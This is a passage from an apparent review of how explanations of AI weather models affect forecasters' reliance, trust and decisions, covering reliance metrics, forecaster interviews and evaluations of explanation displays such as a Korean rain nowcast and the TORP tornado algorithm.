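| Both | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the model | 30 | 15 | 24 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Only the forecaster | 10 | 7 | 4 | 30 | 21 | 12 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 78 | 100 | 76 | 70 |

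The explanation raises her accuracy from 72% to 78% when the model is strong, but the same change in behaviour lowers it from 76% to 70% when the model is weak.

Without the explanation, the expert switched to the model's answer 50% of the time when it was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. With the explanation, she switched 80% and 60% of the time. Both figures rose by 30 percentage points, so the explanation made her more willing to follow the model but no better at telling when it was right. This improves her decisions only if the model is right more often than she is when they disagree. Guo and colleagues distinguish between following a model too seldom and following it in the wrong cases, and here the explanation changed only how often she followed it.

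She also never does better with the model than the more accurate of the two would do alone. The strong model alone would have been right about 80 storms, and in the weak-model case she would have been right about 80 on her own.

Real experiments have produced similar patterns. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples adopted correct advice more often than people who saw feature attributions, but resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by about 2 to 4 percentage points. The paper warns against taking this as evidence that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because it found no reliable difference between their effects on responses to each kind.

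Combining the two rates into one number can hide how each one changed. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate at which people adopt correct advice by the rate at which they adopt wrong advice. For the forecaster in the example, this ratio falls from 1.67 to 1.33 even when she uses the strong model and her accuracy rises.

Researchers disagree on what counts as over-reliance. The forecaster with the strong model and no explanation gave up a right answer for a wrong one three times. Schemmer and colleagues consider only the ten cases where she was initially right and the model was wrong, so she over-relied in 30% of them. An older and still common approach counts every wrong answer that matches the model's. That adds the ten storms where she was wrong to begin with, and makes 13 out of 20 pieces of wrong advice, or 65%. Raees and Papangelis, in their appendix, divide the three by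 all 40 initial disagreements and get 7.5%. All three numbers describe the same behaviour, so readers can't compare over-reliance across studies without checking the denominators. Campagner (2026) lists many more formulas, including the ratio of correct to incorrect disagreements.

### Accuracy

Accuracy, the share of final decisions that turn out to be right, is closer to what a weather service cares about. It shows whether people made better decisions overall but doesn't explain why.

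Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that is right 70% of the time. People without explanations accept half of its recommendations, more or less at random, and are right 50% of the time. Two different explanations both raise this to 60%. With one, people accept only 30% of the recommendations, but every one they accept is correct. With the other, they accept 90%, and every recommendation they reject was correct. A study that reported only accuracy would rate the two explanations equally, although one made people much better at picking out good advice and the other made them worse. (In both cases they would have done better still to accept everything.)

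Accuracy can also rise when people have no idea which advice is right. If the model is right with probability *q* on yes-or-no questions, and a person accepts a share *A* of its recommendations at random, her expected accuracy is

$$Aq + (1-A)(1-q)$$

With the 70% accurate model, accepting half of the recommendations gives 50% accuracy, and accepting nine in ten gives 66%. Anything that makes people more compliant will therefore look like an improvement if the model is better than chance, but compliance alone can't raise their accuracy above the model's 70%.

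Another weakness of accuracy for forecasters is that, unlike the cost-loss rule, it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The rain forecasts in the earlier example were right on 83% of days but worse than useless to someone who could protect herself cheaply. The problem is worse for rare events. If two storms in a hundred produce large hail, a forecaster who never warns of it is right 98% of the time.

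When forecasters give probabilities, researchers need a score from forecast verification instead, often the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. In the weight-of-advice example, raising the probability of hail from 20% to 30% improves the forecaster's score for that storm from 0.64 to 0.49 if hail falls, and worsens it from 0.04 to 0.09 if none does.

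### Time and workload

Time and effort reduce the utility of a decision. Researchers can time decisions without questioning participants, but a forecaster may decide faster either because the explanation made the model easy to check or because they stopped checking it. Researchers also have to look at accuracy to tell which.

The best-known questionnaire for measuring mental effort is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which dates from the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own effort, frustration and performance. Researchers usually combine the six ratings into one score, which can hide a trade-off. For example, the score may not change if an explanation takes more thought to read but makes the forecaster less frustrated. People also give the ratings after the task, so a score for a whole shift averages the ten minutes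 when three storms turned severe with the hours when little happened.

A few researchers have tried to measure workload without self-report. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory experiment that used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. A higher workload isn't necessarily a bad result, because an explanation may help someone catch a model's error precisely by making them stop and think. A workload score alone isn't enough to judge whether the better decisions are worth the effort.

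### What researchers measure in practice

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies, nearly all of which included people with medical training. About 30 studies measured trust, mostly with rating scales. Twenty-three measured how well people did the task with the system's help, 15 measured intention to use the system, and 12 measured speed. Twenty assessed mental effort, five of them with NASA-TLX.

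The review defines "reliance" as willingness to hand control to the machine, and lists it in only two studies. It has a separate category, "explanation power", for an explanation's capacity to make someone accept a prediction. Ten studies measured this by whether people changed their answers or views, or by whether they agreed with the system. Even if those ten are included, only about one study in seven measured reliance in any form.

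Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies from several fields, all of which measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Researchers showed little agreement on which measures to use. Sixteen studies reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, ten relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance and eight under-reliance. The agreement fraction and the switch fraction each appeared in eight studies, and the weight of advice in one. Because the review excluded studies without behavioural measures, it can't show how often researchers use ratings alone.

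The healthcare studies mostly recruited relevant experts, but they averaged about 35 participants and often collected opinions. The studies in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged about 309 participants and measured behavior, but 20 of the 22 recruited crowd workers or other lay people, and seven used a simulated AI. Neither set offers much evidence about how expert forecasters make decisions.

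Poor reporting is another problem. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues urged AI researchers to describe their participants, instructions, tasks and measures as fully as experimental psychologists do. Several years later, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues still had to exclude 19 healthcare papers because they left out study details.

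### Why studies of experts are difficult

Experts are scarce and busy, so studies of them are often small. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies in the healthcare review, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. Small samples are a particular problem for the appropriate-reliance rates, because each rate uses only a fraction of the decisions. Suppose 20 forecasters each judge ten storms, and the storms divide as they do for the strong model in the table. That makes 200 decisions, but the forecaster will be right and the model wrong in only about 20 of them. An estimated self-reliance of 0.7 would then have a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, and more if some forecasters are consistently more stubborn than others. Researchers comparing two groups of this size would struggle to detect a fall from 0.7 to 0.4.

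Severe weather is also rare. If two storms in a hundred produce large hail, the same 200 decisions include about four hailstorms. Researchers can wait for more hailstorms or fill the experiment with past ones from an archive. Using the archive is quicker, but forecasters may then expect every case to turn severe, because studies rarely recruit them to look at quiet weather. They may also lower their threshold for issuing a warning as a result.

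Researchers change the mix of model errors for the same reason. The hotel-review AI was right about 86% of reviews, but Schemmer and colleagues selected equal numbers of its successes and failures so that they had enough wrong advice to measure self-reliance. As a result, the advice participants saw was no better than chance. Reluctance to follow advice does little harm in that situation but a great deal when 86% of the advice is right, so the accuracy figures from such an experiment don't carry over to ordinary use. The two rates might carry over better, but only if people treat a model that is often wrong the same way they treat one that is rarely wrong.

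The appropriate-reliance rates also require participants to give a first answer before they see the AI's advice, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for one. Forecasters don't normally work this way. ProbSevere's outlines, for example, are on the screen while they are still making up their minds. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a first answer changes the task. Someone who has already thought a case through may be less likely to accept bad advice, but may also stick to her first answer when the advice is good. They suspect this is one reason their participants adopted so little of the AI's correct advice, only 30% of it without explanations.

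One alternative is to show people the advice from the start and estimate what each would have decided without it, based on the decisions of others who worked on the same cases without advice. The estimate may be wrong for any given person. Another alternative is to compare only the final decisions of forecasters with and without explanations. This is much closer to how forecasters work, and it can show whether the explanations improved decisions on average, but not which forecasters changed their minds.

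## What forecasters say in interviews

Before building an explanation display, developers can ask forecasters what they want to know about a model. Cains and colleagues did this with 16 National Weather Service forecasters, each from a different local office, between October 2021 and May 2022. The forecasters had a median of 16 years' experience in the service. Each spent about 90 minutes online with the researchers, looking at one of two experimental AI products they had never seen.

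Seven forecasters saw a model that gave the probability of hail at least an inch across. The other nine saw a neural network that gave the probability that each storm was a supercell (a storm with a rotating updraft), part of a line of storms, or disorganised. Forecasters find this property, called *storm mode*, hard to predict, and it matters because different modes bring different hazards.

### What they called essential

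Before the interview, each forecaster recalled a recent severe-weather event that had been hard to forecast. With that event in mind, they rated 20 items, each a feature of guidance or a fact about it, as essential, useful or unnecessary. They rated each item twice, once for learning to use new guidance and once for using it on shift. The table sorts the items by whether at least half of the forecasters rated them essential.

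| Where at least half called it essential | Items |
|---|---|
| In training and on shift | Comparing the guidance with observations; knowing its failure modes; knowing how it verifies; knowing how it verifies against other guidance; interacting with it; seeing the inputs behind a given output; knowing the input variables |
| In training only | Knowing why it works or fails; knowing how its output is derived; knowing the training data; examining its predictions for past cases |
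| On shift only | Comparing it with similar guidance for the same time; seeing how its forecasts change over time |
| In neither | Knowing how each input is weighted or affects the outcome; knowing which inputs were most important; knowing the AI technique; knowing the developers; assessing variability across cases; resemblance to existing products; smoothed output |

Two of the items in the last row describe feature attribution. The questionnaire gave rankings and heatmaps as examples for the item about the most important inputs. Fewer than half of the forecasters called either item essential, in training or on shift.

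The forecasters did want other kinds of explanation. In training, at least half called it essential to know why guidance works or fails. Even on shift, at least half wanted to see the inputs behind a particular output. ProbSevere shows roughly this when a forecaster hovers over a storm, but the forecaster still has to judge which of the values matter.

This is only weak evidence against attribution. As many as seven of the 16 could have called each item essential, and others may have found it useful. Some remarks in the interviews also support attribution. Of the seven forecasters who saw the hail model, two said that the list of inputs made no difference to their trust, partly because they still didn't know how sensitive the model was to each one, which is what attribution scores are supposed to show. Another forecaster noticed a supercell prediction behind the leading line of storms, where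 it seemed odd, and wanted to know the inputs so as to look at them.

One forecaster gave a more worrying reason for wanting to know how the output was derived. Knowing this would save time by removing the need to check all the other parameters. But a forecaster who stops looking at wind shear because the model already uses it loses a chance to notice that the model is wrong.

### How reading about a product changed their trust

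In the main part of the interview, each forecaster read a short introduction to the product and rated its trustworthiness from 0 ("can't be trusted at all") to 10 ("completely trustworthy"). They then went through six virtual sticky notes, each linked to information about one aspect of the product, and thought aloud as they read. They sorted the notes by whether the information lowered their trust, raised it or made no difference, then rated the product's trustworthiness again.

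Verification statistics raised trust for 14 of the 16 forecasters, a description of the AI technique raised it for 13, and information about who had built the model raised it for 11. All nine who could explore the storm-mode output interactively said that this raised their trust, partly because they could check whether the storms developed as they would expect. The first trust ratings ran from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ran from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher.

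Very little of the information lowered anyone's trust. One forecaster wanted a longer training record, and two were wary because the developers had trained the storm-mode network on one physical model and then applied it to another. But the information was mostly favourable, and members of the research team had developed the products it described, though they took no part in the interviews or the analysis. Nobody read about a bad model, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the forecasters would have spotted one. Cains and colleagues didn't score any forecasts, so we also can't tell whether a final rating of 8 was too high, too low or about right.

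In the survey, fewer than half of the forecasters had called it essential to know the AI technique or the developers, yet reading about them raised most forecasters' trust ratings. Perhaps people report more trust after learning almost anything reassuring about a model. If so, forecasters who saw an attribution heatmap would probably report more trust too, whether or not it helped them decide on a warning.

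People had labelled the storm-mode network's training images by hand. Several forecasters were glad that humans had been involved, but others saw the labels as a source of error, since experts disagree about how to classify storms.

Many forecasters judged the products by whether the output matched their understanding of how storms behave. One gave the storm-mode network an 8 because its output matched, but added that a mismatch wouldn't have made it wrong. Higgs and colleagues' results with the Lorenz-63 network support that caution. Cains and colleagues suggest studying what forecasters do when an explanation contradicts their understanding of the atmosphere.

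Forecasters could give the product a high rating and still not be ready to use it. One whose final rating was 8 wanted personal experience with it first, because machine learning "can get spurious results". Another, whose final rating was 6, wanted to see more events and compare the predictions with real radar. The interviews recorded intentions rather than behaviour, and Cains and colleagues suggest studying the gap between the two next.

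The researchers also tested whether the word "AI" affected people's reactions. They told ten forecasters that the product was AI and told the other six only that it was "new guidance". The label made no meaningful difference to these results, but only a large effect would have been visible in groups this small. The unlabelled version also still named the technique, which made two forecasters think of AI.

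*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combines these interviews with 13 more about a coastal fog product, held between December 2022 and July 2023. Across both sets, 12 forecasters learned only at the end that their product was AI. None said that this counted against it, and some became more excited. One admitted assuming that a product would be better if it used machine learning, but suspected that this was the wrong way to think.

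None of the 29 forecasters opposed using AI. Wirz and colleagues caution that opponents may have declined to take part or been reluctant to speak up in front of researchers. Forecasters in the later interviews had more experience with AI products and supported using AI with more reservations.

### Learning before the season

The forecasters had far more information than they could use, and many described choosing what to leave out. One wanted training before the storm season on how the probabilities were derived, but did not particularly need that material on the day of a severe event. Another was happy to learn as much as possible, "but obviously not in a warning scenario". A third sometimes wished to know more about what goes into products but said that high-impact events leave too little time. In the survey, the forecasters likewise considered knowing how output is derived and what data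 the model learned from to be essential only when they were learning to use the model.

Global explanations fit this schedule well. Local explanations aren't available until the storm happens, but developers could use archived storms to teach forecasters what a suspicious explanation looks like, so that they have less to work out on shift. At least half of the forecasters said that examining past predictions during training was essential, and one described going back to a new tool after an event to see whether it would have helped.

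Cains and colleagues describe forecasters' trust as developing in three overlapping phases: they first encounter the guidance, then study it away from their shifts, and then watch how it performs in real weather. The 16 forecasters had reached only the first phase with these two products, so their ratings were first impressions.

### Whether a good model needs explaining

Forecasters disagreed about how much they need to know about a model that performs well. One said they would "latch on to it right away" and, as a working forecaster, didn't need to know what was in it. Another wanted to know a model's strengths and limitations, but not necessarily how it derived its output. A third thought it essential to know how models are put together. A fourth distrusted black boxes and wouldn't believe in a model without both understanding it and seeing it in action.

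This disagreement lessens over time. The forecaster who distrusted black boxes also said that how a model works matters less once forecasters trust it, except where the model is very sensitive to a variable such as humidity. Forecasters on both sides wanted to see how a model performed, preferably in their own area and over many cases.

Forecasters in the fog interviews were divided in the same way. Some cared mainly about whether a product verified well and helped them do their job. One thought forecasters would find it hard to trust a black box even after seeing good verification, and wanted "a bit of a peek under the hood". This forecaster had seen colleagues come to trust the National Blend of Models, which combines the output of many models, once they could see what went into it. The interview included information about what the fog model was picking up on, and the forecaster thought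 this kind of information would help.

Another fog forecaster, who had used machine learning in a master's degree, gave a better argument for looking beyond a model's track record. A model that has learned from data may do well in familiar conditions but "totally fall apart" outside them, because no physical laws constrain it. The entire test set might contain only one example of an extreme event for a given county. The forecaster also feared that people would come to trust such tools and then use them in situations they weren't built for.

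That argument partly settles the disagreement. For ordinary weather, forecasters can compare hundreds of predictions with what happened, and a good record may be enough. When the record contains only one comparable event, they can learn very little from it, so knowing what the model was trained on and which inputs drive its forecast becomes more useful.

Some forecasters needed a more basic explanation than a heatmap. Several believed that AI guidance keeps learning from its mistakes, but developers usually retrain a model only occasionally, if at all. A forecaster who assumes that a model has learned from last week's missed hailstorm may trust it too much this week. Developers could correct that misconception in a few minutes of training for forecasters. Another forecaster praised AI for being free of human bias, although people had used their judgement to make the labels for the storm-mode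 network.

### What "explainable" means to a forecaster

AI researchers often call a model *interpretable* to the degree that people can understand it directly, and *explainable* to the degree that they can understand it with methods applied afterwards, such as feature attribution. In *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) asked more than 25 forecasters what these two words and "trustworthy" meant to them when applied to AI weather guidance.

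In the preliminary results, the forecasters focused on how they would use the guidance to make decisions and communicate. They talked about their own experience with a product, its interface, and whether they would use it when talking with other forecasters, emergency managers and broadcasters. Developers and academics writing about AI focused on technical matters, such as a model's performance and how it was built.

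For the Canton storm, the SHAP scores make the 30% forecast explainable in the researchers' sense. A forecaster might find it explainable only if she could tell an emergency manager why this storm worried her more than the one next to it. The scores could help her do that, but she would have to translate them first. So when forecasters ask for explainable AI in a survey, developers can't assume they want heatmaps.

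In *(Re) Conceptualizing trustworthy AI*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can't build trustworthiness entirely into a system. The forecasters' ratings illustrate why, since the same hand-labelled images reassured some people and worried others.

### Later surveys and workshops

In *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, Harrison, McGovern and colleagues (2025) found few differences between how survey participants evaluated machine-learning products and how they evaluated other guidance. The survey examined a claim often made by people who study weather forecasting, that forecasters hesitate to adopt machine learning because it is opaque. It was carried out at the 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed, a US programme in which forecasters and researchers try out experimental products together. Forecasters, researchers and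 academics differed more over what makes a new product succeed in operations. Harrison and colleagues still call for products whose behaviour can be explained and for thorough training.

Weather services have since begun to run global AI models alongside their physical ones, so forecasters can now talk about them from experience. Remes, Køltzow and colleagues (2026), in *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute*, report on workshops with 50 forecasters in Tromsø, Bergen and Oslo in 2024 and 2025. In Bergen and Oslo, the researchers asked the forecasters what it would take for them to trust AI forecasts as much as forecasts from physical models.

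The forecasters wanted evidence that the AI models did at least as well as the physical ones, including in extreme weather. They wanted to use both side by side for at least six to twelve months, long enough to see many kinds of weather. They also asked for clear information about the training data and for forecasts that made physical sense. They were already this familiar with physical models. In 81% of their comments on how well the existing models predicted things like fog and wind, they expressed confidence in their own judgement, and several of the weaknesses they named matched known weaknesses.

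The needs that Remes and colleagues list don't include feature attribution, but the prepared questions didn't mention it, and each workshop began with presentations on verification. Model developers and verification specialists led the discussions, which Remes and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the answers. One forecaster did wish for a way to look up how the models had done in similar past weather, a kind of explanation that forecasters could consult on shift.

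Some European services already offer part of what the Norwegian forecasters asked for. According to *AICON* (2026), forecasters at the German weather service have compared its AI model with physical models in their daily work since September 2025, as a check before full deployment. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts teaches forecasters about its AI models in webinars. One, *what you need to be aware of when using ECMWF’s ML models* (Plumridge and Haiden, 2025), covers known issues and verification, and another covers case studies.

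In user studies in South Korea, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) identified three things users need to know about a model: its reasoning, its confidence, and its performance in different kinds of rainfall (*Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*).

McGovern's *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* summarises results from the 2024 Hazardous Weather Testbed, where researchers could compare people's opinions of AI models with objective scores. Participants rated forecasts for seven days ahead from three global AI models and from the Global Forecast System, a US physical model. They rated the physical model best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast, the AI model with the highest average rating, best on four. Forecasters and non-forecasters agreed on this order. Participants ranked knowing the developers last among the factors affecting their trust in such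 models, although information about developers had raised trust for 11 of the 16 forecasters in the earlier interviews.

The participants preferred the physical model more often than it got the best objective score, probably because its forecasts had more realistic detail. They may have trusted the AI models too little. But blurred forecasts can get better standard scores than detailed ones, so the participants may instead have seen a real weakness that the scores didn't reflect. Researchers would have to compare the decisions that forecasters made with each model to find out which explanation is right.

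## Forecasters' ratings of explanation displays

In an interview, a forecaster has to imagine most of the explanations she asks for. Some developers have also built a display and asked forecasters to rate it. Kim and colleagues did this in South Korea, building an explanation for each need they had identified: the model's performance in different kinds of rainfall, its reasoning and its confidence.

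They worked with the National Institute of Meteorological Sciences, which had developed the model. The model is a neural network that uses the past hour of radar images to predict whether each point on a map will have heavy rain (over 10 mm an hour), light rain or almost none in each of the next six hours.

The model's forecasts of heavy rain get worse quickly as they look further ahead. Their score falls from 0.43 at one hour to 0.20 at three hours and 0.07 at six, on the measure that ProbSevere's developers used to compare its two versions, where 1 is perfect. A forecaster who uses the model therefore needs to know when to stop relying on it.

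### A track record for each kind of rain

The forecasters wanted to know whether the model made consistent errors in particular kinds of weather. Kim and colleagues trained a second network to sort each radar sequence into one of five rainfall types, such as a monsoon front or an isolated thunderstorm, or a dry category. The display shows how well the model has forecast that type of rain. One chart combines the share of actual rain the model predicted, the share of its rain forecasts that were right, and whether it predicts rain too often.

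This is more relevant to a forecaster than an overall average, but it can be based on few samples. At one hour ahead, the model did best on inland extratropical cyclones (large low-pressure systems), but Kim and colleagues had only 24 labelled samples of those.

The forecaster also sees the wrong record whenever the second network picks the wrong type. The network was right 93% of the time, but dry weather and monsoon fronts over central Korea made up 77% of the samples. If all its mistakes fell on the other four types, it would have been wrong on roughly 30% of those samples. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the network needs more training data before anyone uses it in practice.

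### Heatmaps chosen by a deletion test

Forecasters also wanted to see the early signs of a developing storm, so they would know which places to watch. To show these signs, Kim and colleagues used attribution heatmaps of the radar images. Different attribution methods give different heatmaps, so they used a *deletion test* to choose between the methods.

In this test, the researchers rank the parts of the input by their attribution scores. They delete the highest-ranked few per cent, rerun the model and measure how much worse its forecasts become. Then they delete more and repeat. If the attribution method has found the parts that the model depends on, performance should drop steeply at first and more slowly later.

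A method called integrated gradients did best. It changes a baseline input, such as a blank image, into the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each part of the image along the way.

The deletion test is an imperfect measure of *faithfulness*, or how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. A radar image with holes may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so some of the drop in performance may come from the holes themselves. Koprolin and colleagues checked their heatmaps for Aurora differently, by replacing the model's learned parameters with random ones. The patterns in the heatmaps disappeared, which indicates that they depended on what the model had learned. Neither check requires a forecaster, so neither shows whether forecasters can use the explanations.

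Kim and colleagues asked outside experts to look at heatmaps for cases of extreme rain. In one case, the heatmap highlighted an area along the Taebaek mountains where moist air from the seas on either side of Korea was converging. In another, it seemed to highlight scattered patches of rain that were dying away. Both heatmaps made meteorological sense, but the researchers had selected cases where they hoped to match the heatmaps to recognisable physics.

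When a monsoon front brought rain in from the west, the heatmap's highest scores lay along the edge of the radar's coverage. Kim and colleagues think this happened because the rain was coming from beyond the radar's range, and say the pattern can be considered an artefact.

This heatmap would look the same whether the model relied on the edge because rain from outside first appears there or because it had learned a quirk of the radar images that has little to do with rain. Kim and colleagues also didn't measure how often the model is wrong when its heatmap highlights the edge, so it's not obvious how a forecaster should use the heatmap.

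Averaging the heatmaps from 75 samples showed that the model's prediction for a given point depended mainly on radar data from within about 150 km. Rain moving at 60 km an hour covers that distance in two and a half hours, so the model may have little basis for forecasts three or more hours ahead. This global explanation fits the drop in the model's scores, and a forecaster could learn it in a minute of training. It seems more useful than any of the individual heatmaps, but the display didn't include it.

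### Correcting the model's confidence

Neural networks are often overconfident. Kim and colleagues corrected this with a form of *temperature scaling*. The network gives each kind of rain a score, *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a number *T* before the conversion:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the scores are 4 for heavy rain, 2 for light rain and 1 for none. With *T* = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, the model's confidence in heavy rain is 84%. With *T* = 2, it falls to 63%. Heavy rain is still the most likely outcome, so the predicted rain map stays the same.

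Ordinary temperature scaling uses one value of *T* everywhere. Kim and colleagues used local temperature scaling, in which another network sets a value for each point on the map. They trained a separate network for each lead time.

They measured the improvement with expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its predictions that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If all the predictions had 80% confidence and 70% of them were right, the error would be 0.10.

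| Hours ahead | Score for heavy rain | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.433 | 0.029 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.099 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.170 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.139 | 0.232 | 0.168 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.290 | 0.109 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.320 | 0.003 |

The forecasts needed little correction at a lead time of one hour. The correction matters much more at longer lead times, where the model was highly overconfident. After correction, a gap of 17 percentage points remained at four hours but almost none at six. This unevenness may be partly because Kim and colleagues calculated the errors from random samples of points. An average over the whole map can also hide poor calibration in heavy rain, which usually covers only a small area.

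In theory, corrected confidence should be the most useful of the three explanations for making decisions. A forecaster who acts when the probability of heavy rain exceeds 70% would act on the original 84% but not on the corrected 63%.

### What four forecasters thought

Four forecasters from Korea's weather service tried three clickable mock-ups of the display. One showed only the model's predictions, and another added the three explanations. The third simplified the heatmaps and added maps of data that the model doesn't use, so that forecasters could check its predictions against other evidence. The forecasters used five-point scales to rate their trust in the predictions, how easy each explanation was to understand, and whether they would use it in practice.

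The forecasters reported more trust in the predictions when they had explanations. The track records and the confidence maps both raised trust somewhat. The forecasters found the heatmaps hard to understand. They thought they were unlikely to use the heatmaps or the confidence maps at work, because both took effort to understand and forecasters often have to decide quickly. They also wanted a link to the software they already use.

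Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that the explanations "increase decision utility and user trust". The ratings give some support to the claim about trust, though with only four forecasters, a one-point change in one person's answer shifts the average by a quarter of a point. The ratings don't support the claim about decision utility, because the study didn't measure forecast decisions with or without the explanations. The closest question was whether forecasters would use each explanation in practice, and they thought they were unlikely to use two of the three.

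Even the rise in trust is hard to interpret, because the explanations didn't make the predicted rain maps more accurate. A forecaster who sees how poorly the model predicts heavy rain six hours ahead should trust those predictions less.

Kim and colleagues could have given the same four forecasters a set of past cases, shown them explanations for half of the cases, and scored the forecasts they made. This would have been a small test of whether the explanations improved decisions.

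### Forecasters try a tornado tool

A larger trial in the United States came closer to real decisions by having 18 forecasters try the Tornado Probability Algorithm (TORP) in simulated warning operations (Sandmæl, Smith and colleagues, 2023, *The 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed Experimental Warning Program Radar Convective Applications Experiment*). TORP searches radar data for areas of strong rotation and uses a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to estimate the probability that each area is a tornado. Its developers want it to replace an algorithm from the 1990s that detects only about 5–17% of tornadic circulations.

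TORP marks each area of rotation with an icon whose colour shows the probability. Hovering over the icon opens a list of the model's inputs, with indicators of whether each value is changing. Some inputs are also labelled from "low" to "extreme" by comparison with past severe storms. The list doesn't show how much each input contributed to the probability, which some forecasters in the earlier interviews had wanted to know. But a forecaster can check parts of the list quickly. For example, if a drop in one radar measurement suggests flying debris, she can look for the same sign on the radar image.

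Sixteen of the forecasters came from the National Weather Service and two from the US Air Force. The researchers chose the Weather Service forecasters from applicants, based mainly on their statements about why they wanted to take part, so the group was probably more open to new tools than most forecasters. The forecasters worked in pairs on both past and live storms, and a facilitator encouraged them to discuss what they saw.

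Nearly all of the forecasters (94%) agreed that TORP increased their confidence in warning situations. After each case, the researchers asked whether TORP had helped increase the lead time of tornado warnings, and 71% of the answers were yes. Forecasters said that with support from the algorithm, they would not have to wait for one more radar scan before deciding.

However, the researchers designed the trial to collect feedback, without a control group. They didn't measure how much earlier the warnings came or whether more of them were false. No group saw TORP's probabilities without the list of inputs, so the ratings don't show whether the list added anything.

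### Signs of over-reliance

In one account from the trial, a forecaster missed a weak tornado in a line of storms, then noticed that TORP had given it a relatively high probability. When another area of rotation reached the same range, 40–45%, the forecaster issued a warning, and a tornado formed 10–12 minutes later. Another forecaster issued a warning for a storm that had not looked dangerous on radar. A tornado report soon followed, and the forecaster said that without TORP they "would have missed it completely".

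In both cases, the forecaster rightly gave TORP's output more weight than the radar alone would have justified. But these cases can't show how often TORP leads forecasters to issue a warning when no tornado follows. *The tornado probability algorithm*, a companion paper on the model, reports that at a 50% threshold TORP detects 57% of tornadoes and half of its alarms are false. Lowering the threshold to 40% would normally detect more tornadoes but also produce more false alarms.

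That could still be a reasonable trade-off. If tornadoes follow 40% of the storms that TORP gives a 40% chance, 60% of warnings for those storms will be false, which is within the Weather Service's limit of 71%. It is more worrying that the forecaster chose the new threshold after one missed tornado. A table showing how often tornadoes had followed earlier forecasts of 40–45% would have been a much better guide.

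Forecasters found TORP most helpful in marginal cases, such as weak tornadoes in lines of storms. A good model can add the most in these cases, but forecasters also have the least evidence of their own to correct a bad one. Some forecasters were comfortable using TORP as the main basis for a tornado warning in certain situations, while many others stressed that they would still make the decision themselves.

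Sandmæl and colleagues also report that most of TORP's false detections came from clutter near the ground and had probabilities below 20%, so forecasters could easily dismiss them. Large hail can also corrupt the wind measurements, and those errors tend to produce higher probabilities. Experienced forecasters can recognise hail contamination on radar, but people with less training may be misled.

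Many forecasters said they became more tolerant of false detections once they understood how and why TORP responded to bad data. This is good if they can now recognise those detections and ignore them, but if they just mind the errors less, they may be more likely to follow TORP when it is wrong. The ratings don't distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers could have tested this by including storms with corrupted data and counting the warnings forecasters issued.

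### Too much on the screen

Sandmæl and colleagues report no measure of workload, but the forecasters' comments suggest that the display could both reduce and add to it. The coloured icons helped them decide which storms to examine first, especially when many were active. But they thought the hover list showed too many inputs by default and wanted it better organised. One forecaster was unsure about using TORP at all, partly for this reason.

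The developers changed the display during the trial. In the second week, they let forecasters choose which inputs to list and added a slider to hide low-probability detections. Forecasters liked being able to customise the list but didn't want to have to trim it before starting work, so the developers shortened the default version for the third week. The changes probably made TORP easier to use, but they also meant that forecasters in different weeks rated different displays.

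One forecaster used TORP alongside another new algorithm, which detects larger areas of rotation in storms. The two tools used slightly different colour scales, so their icons for the same storm suggested different levels of danger. The forecaster knew that the tools measured different things but still had to stop and work out why the colours didn't match. Sandmæl and colleagues note that such a pause could delay a warning.

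### When explanations disagree

Explanations of the same model can also conflict. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that makes such conflicts visible. It places three sets of feature attributions side by side, with squares laid over them to show how often each range of values appears in the model's own decision rules.

The researchers applied it to a random forest that compares a weather model with observations. For each of 2,148 events, the forest predicts whether ice cloud appeared in the weather model only, in the observations only, or in both. The three attribution methods gave similar patterns, but the rules sometimes differed from them. For example, the minimum height of an event appeared in many rules, though its attribution scores were mostly close to zero.

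Both can be faithful, because they measure different things. An input can appear in many branches of the trees without having much effect on the average prediction. Attribution methods also work in different ways. LIME fits a simple linear model around one prediction, while some versions of SHAP estimate contributions by sampling. In the researchers' other example, on credit risk, such methods sometimes disagreed about how much a feature mattered.

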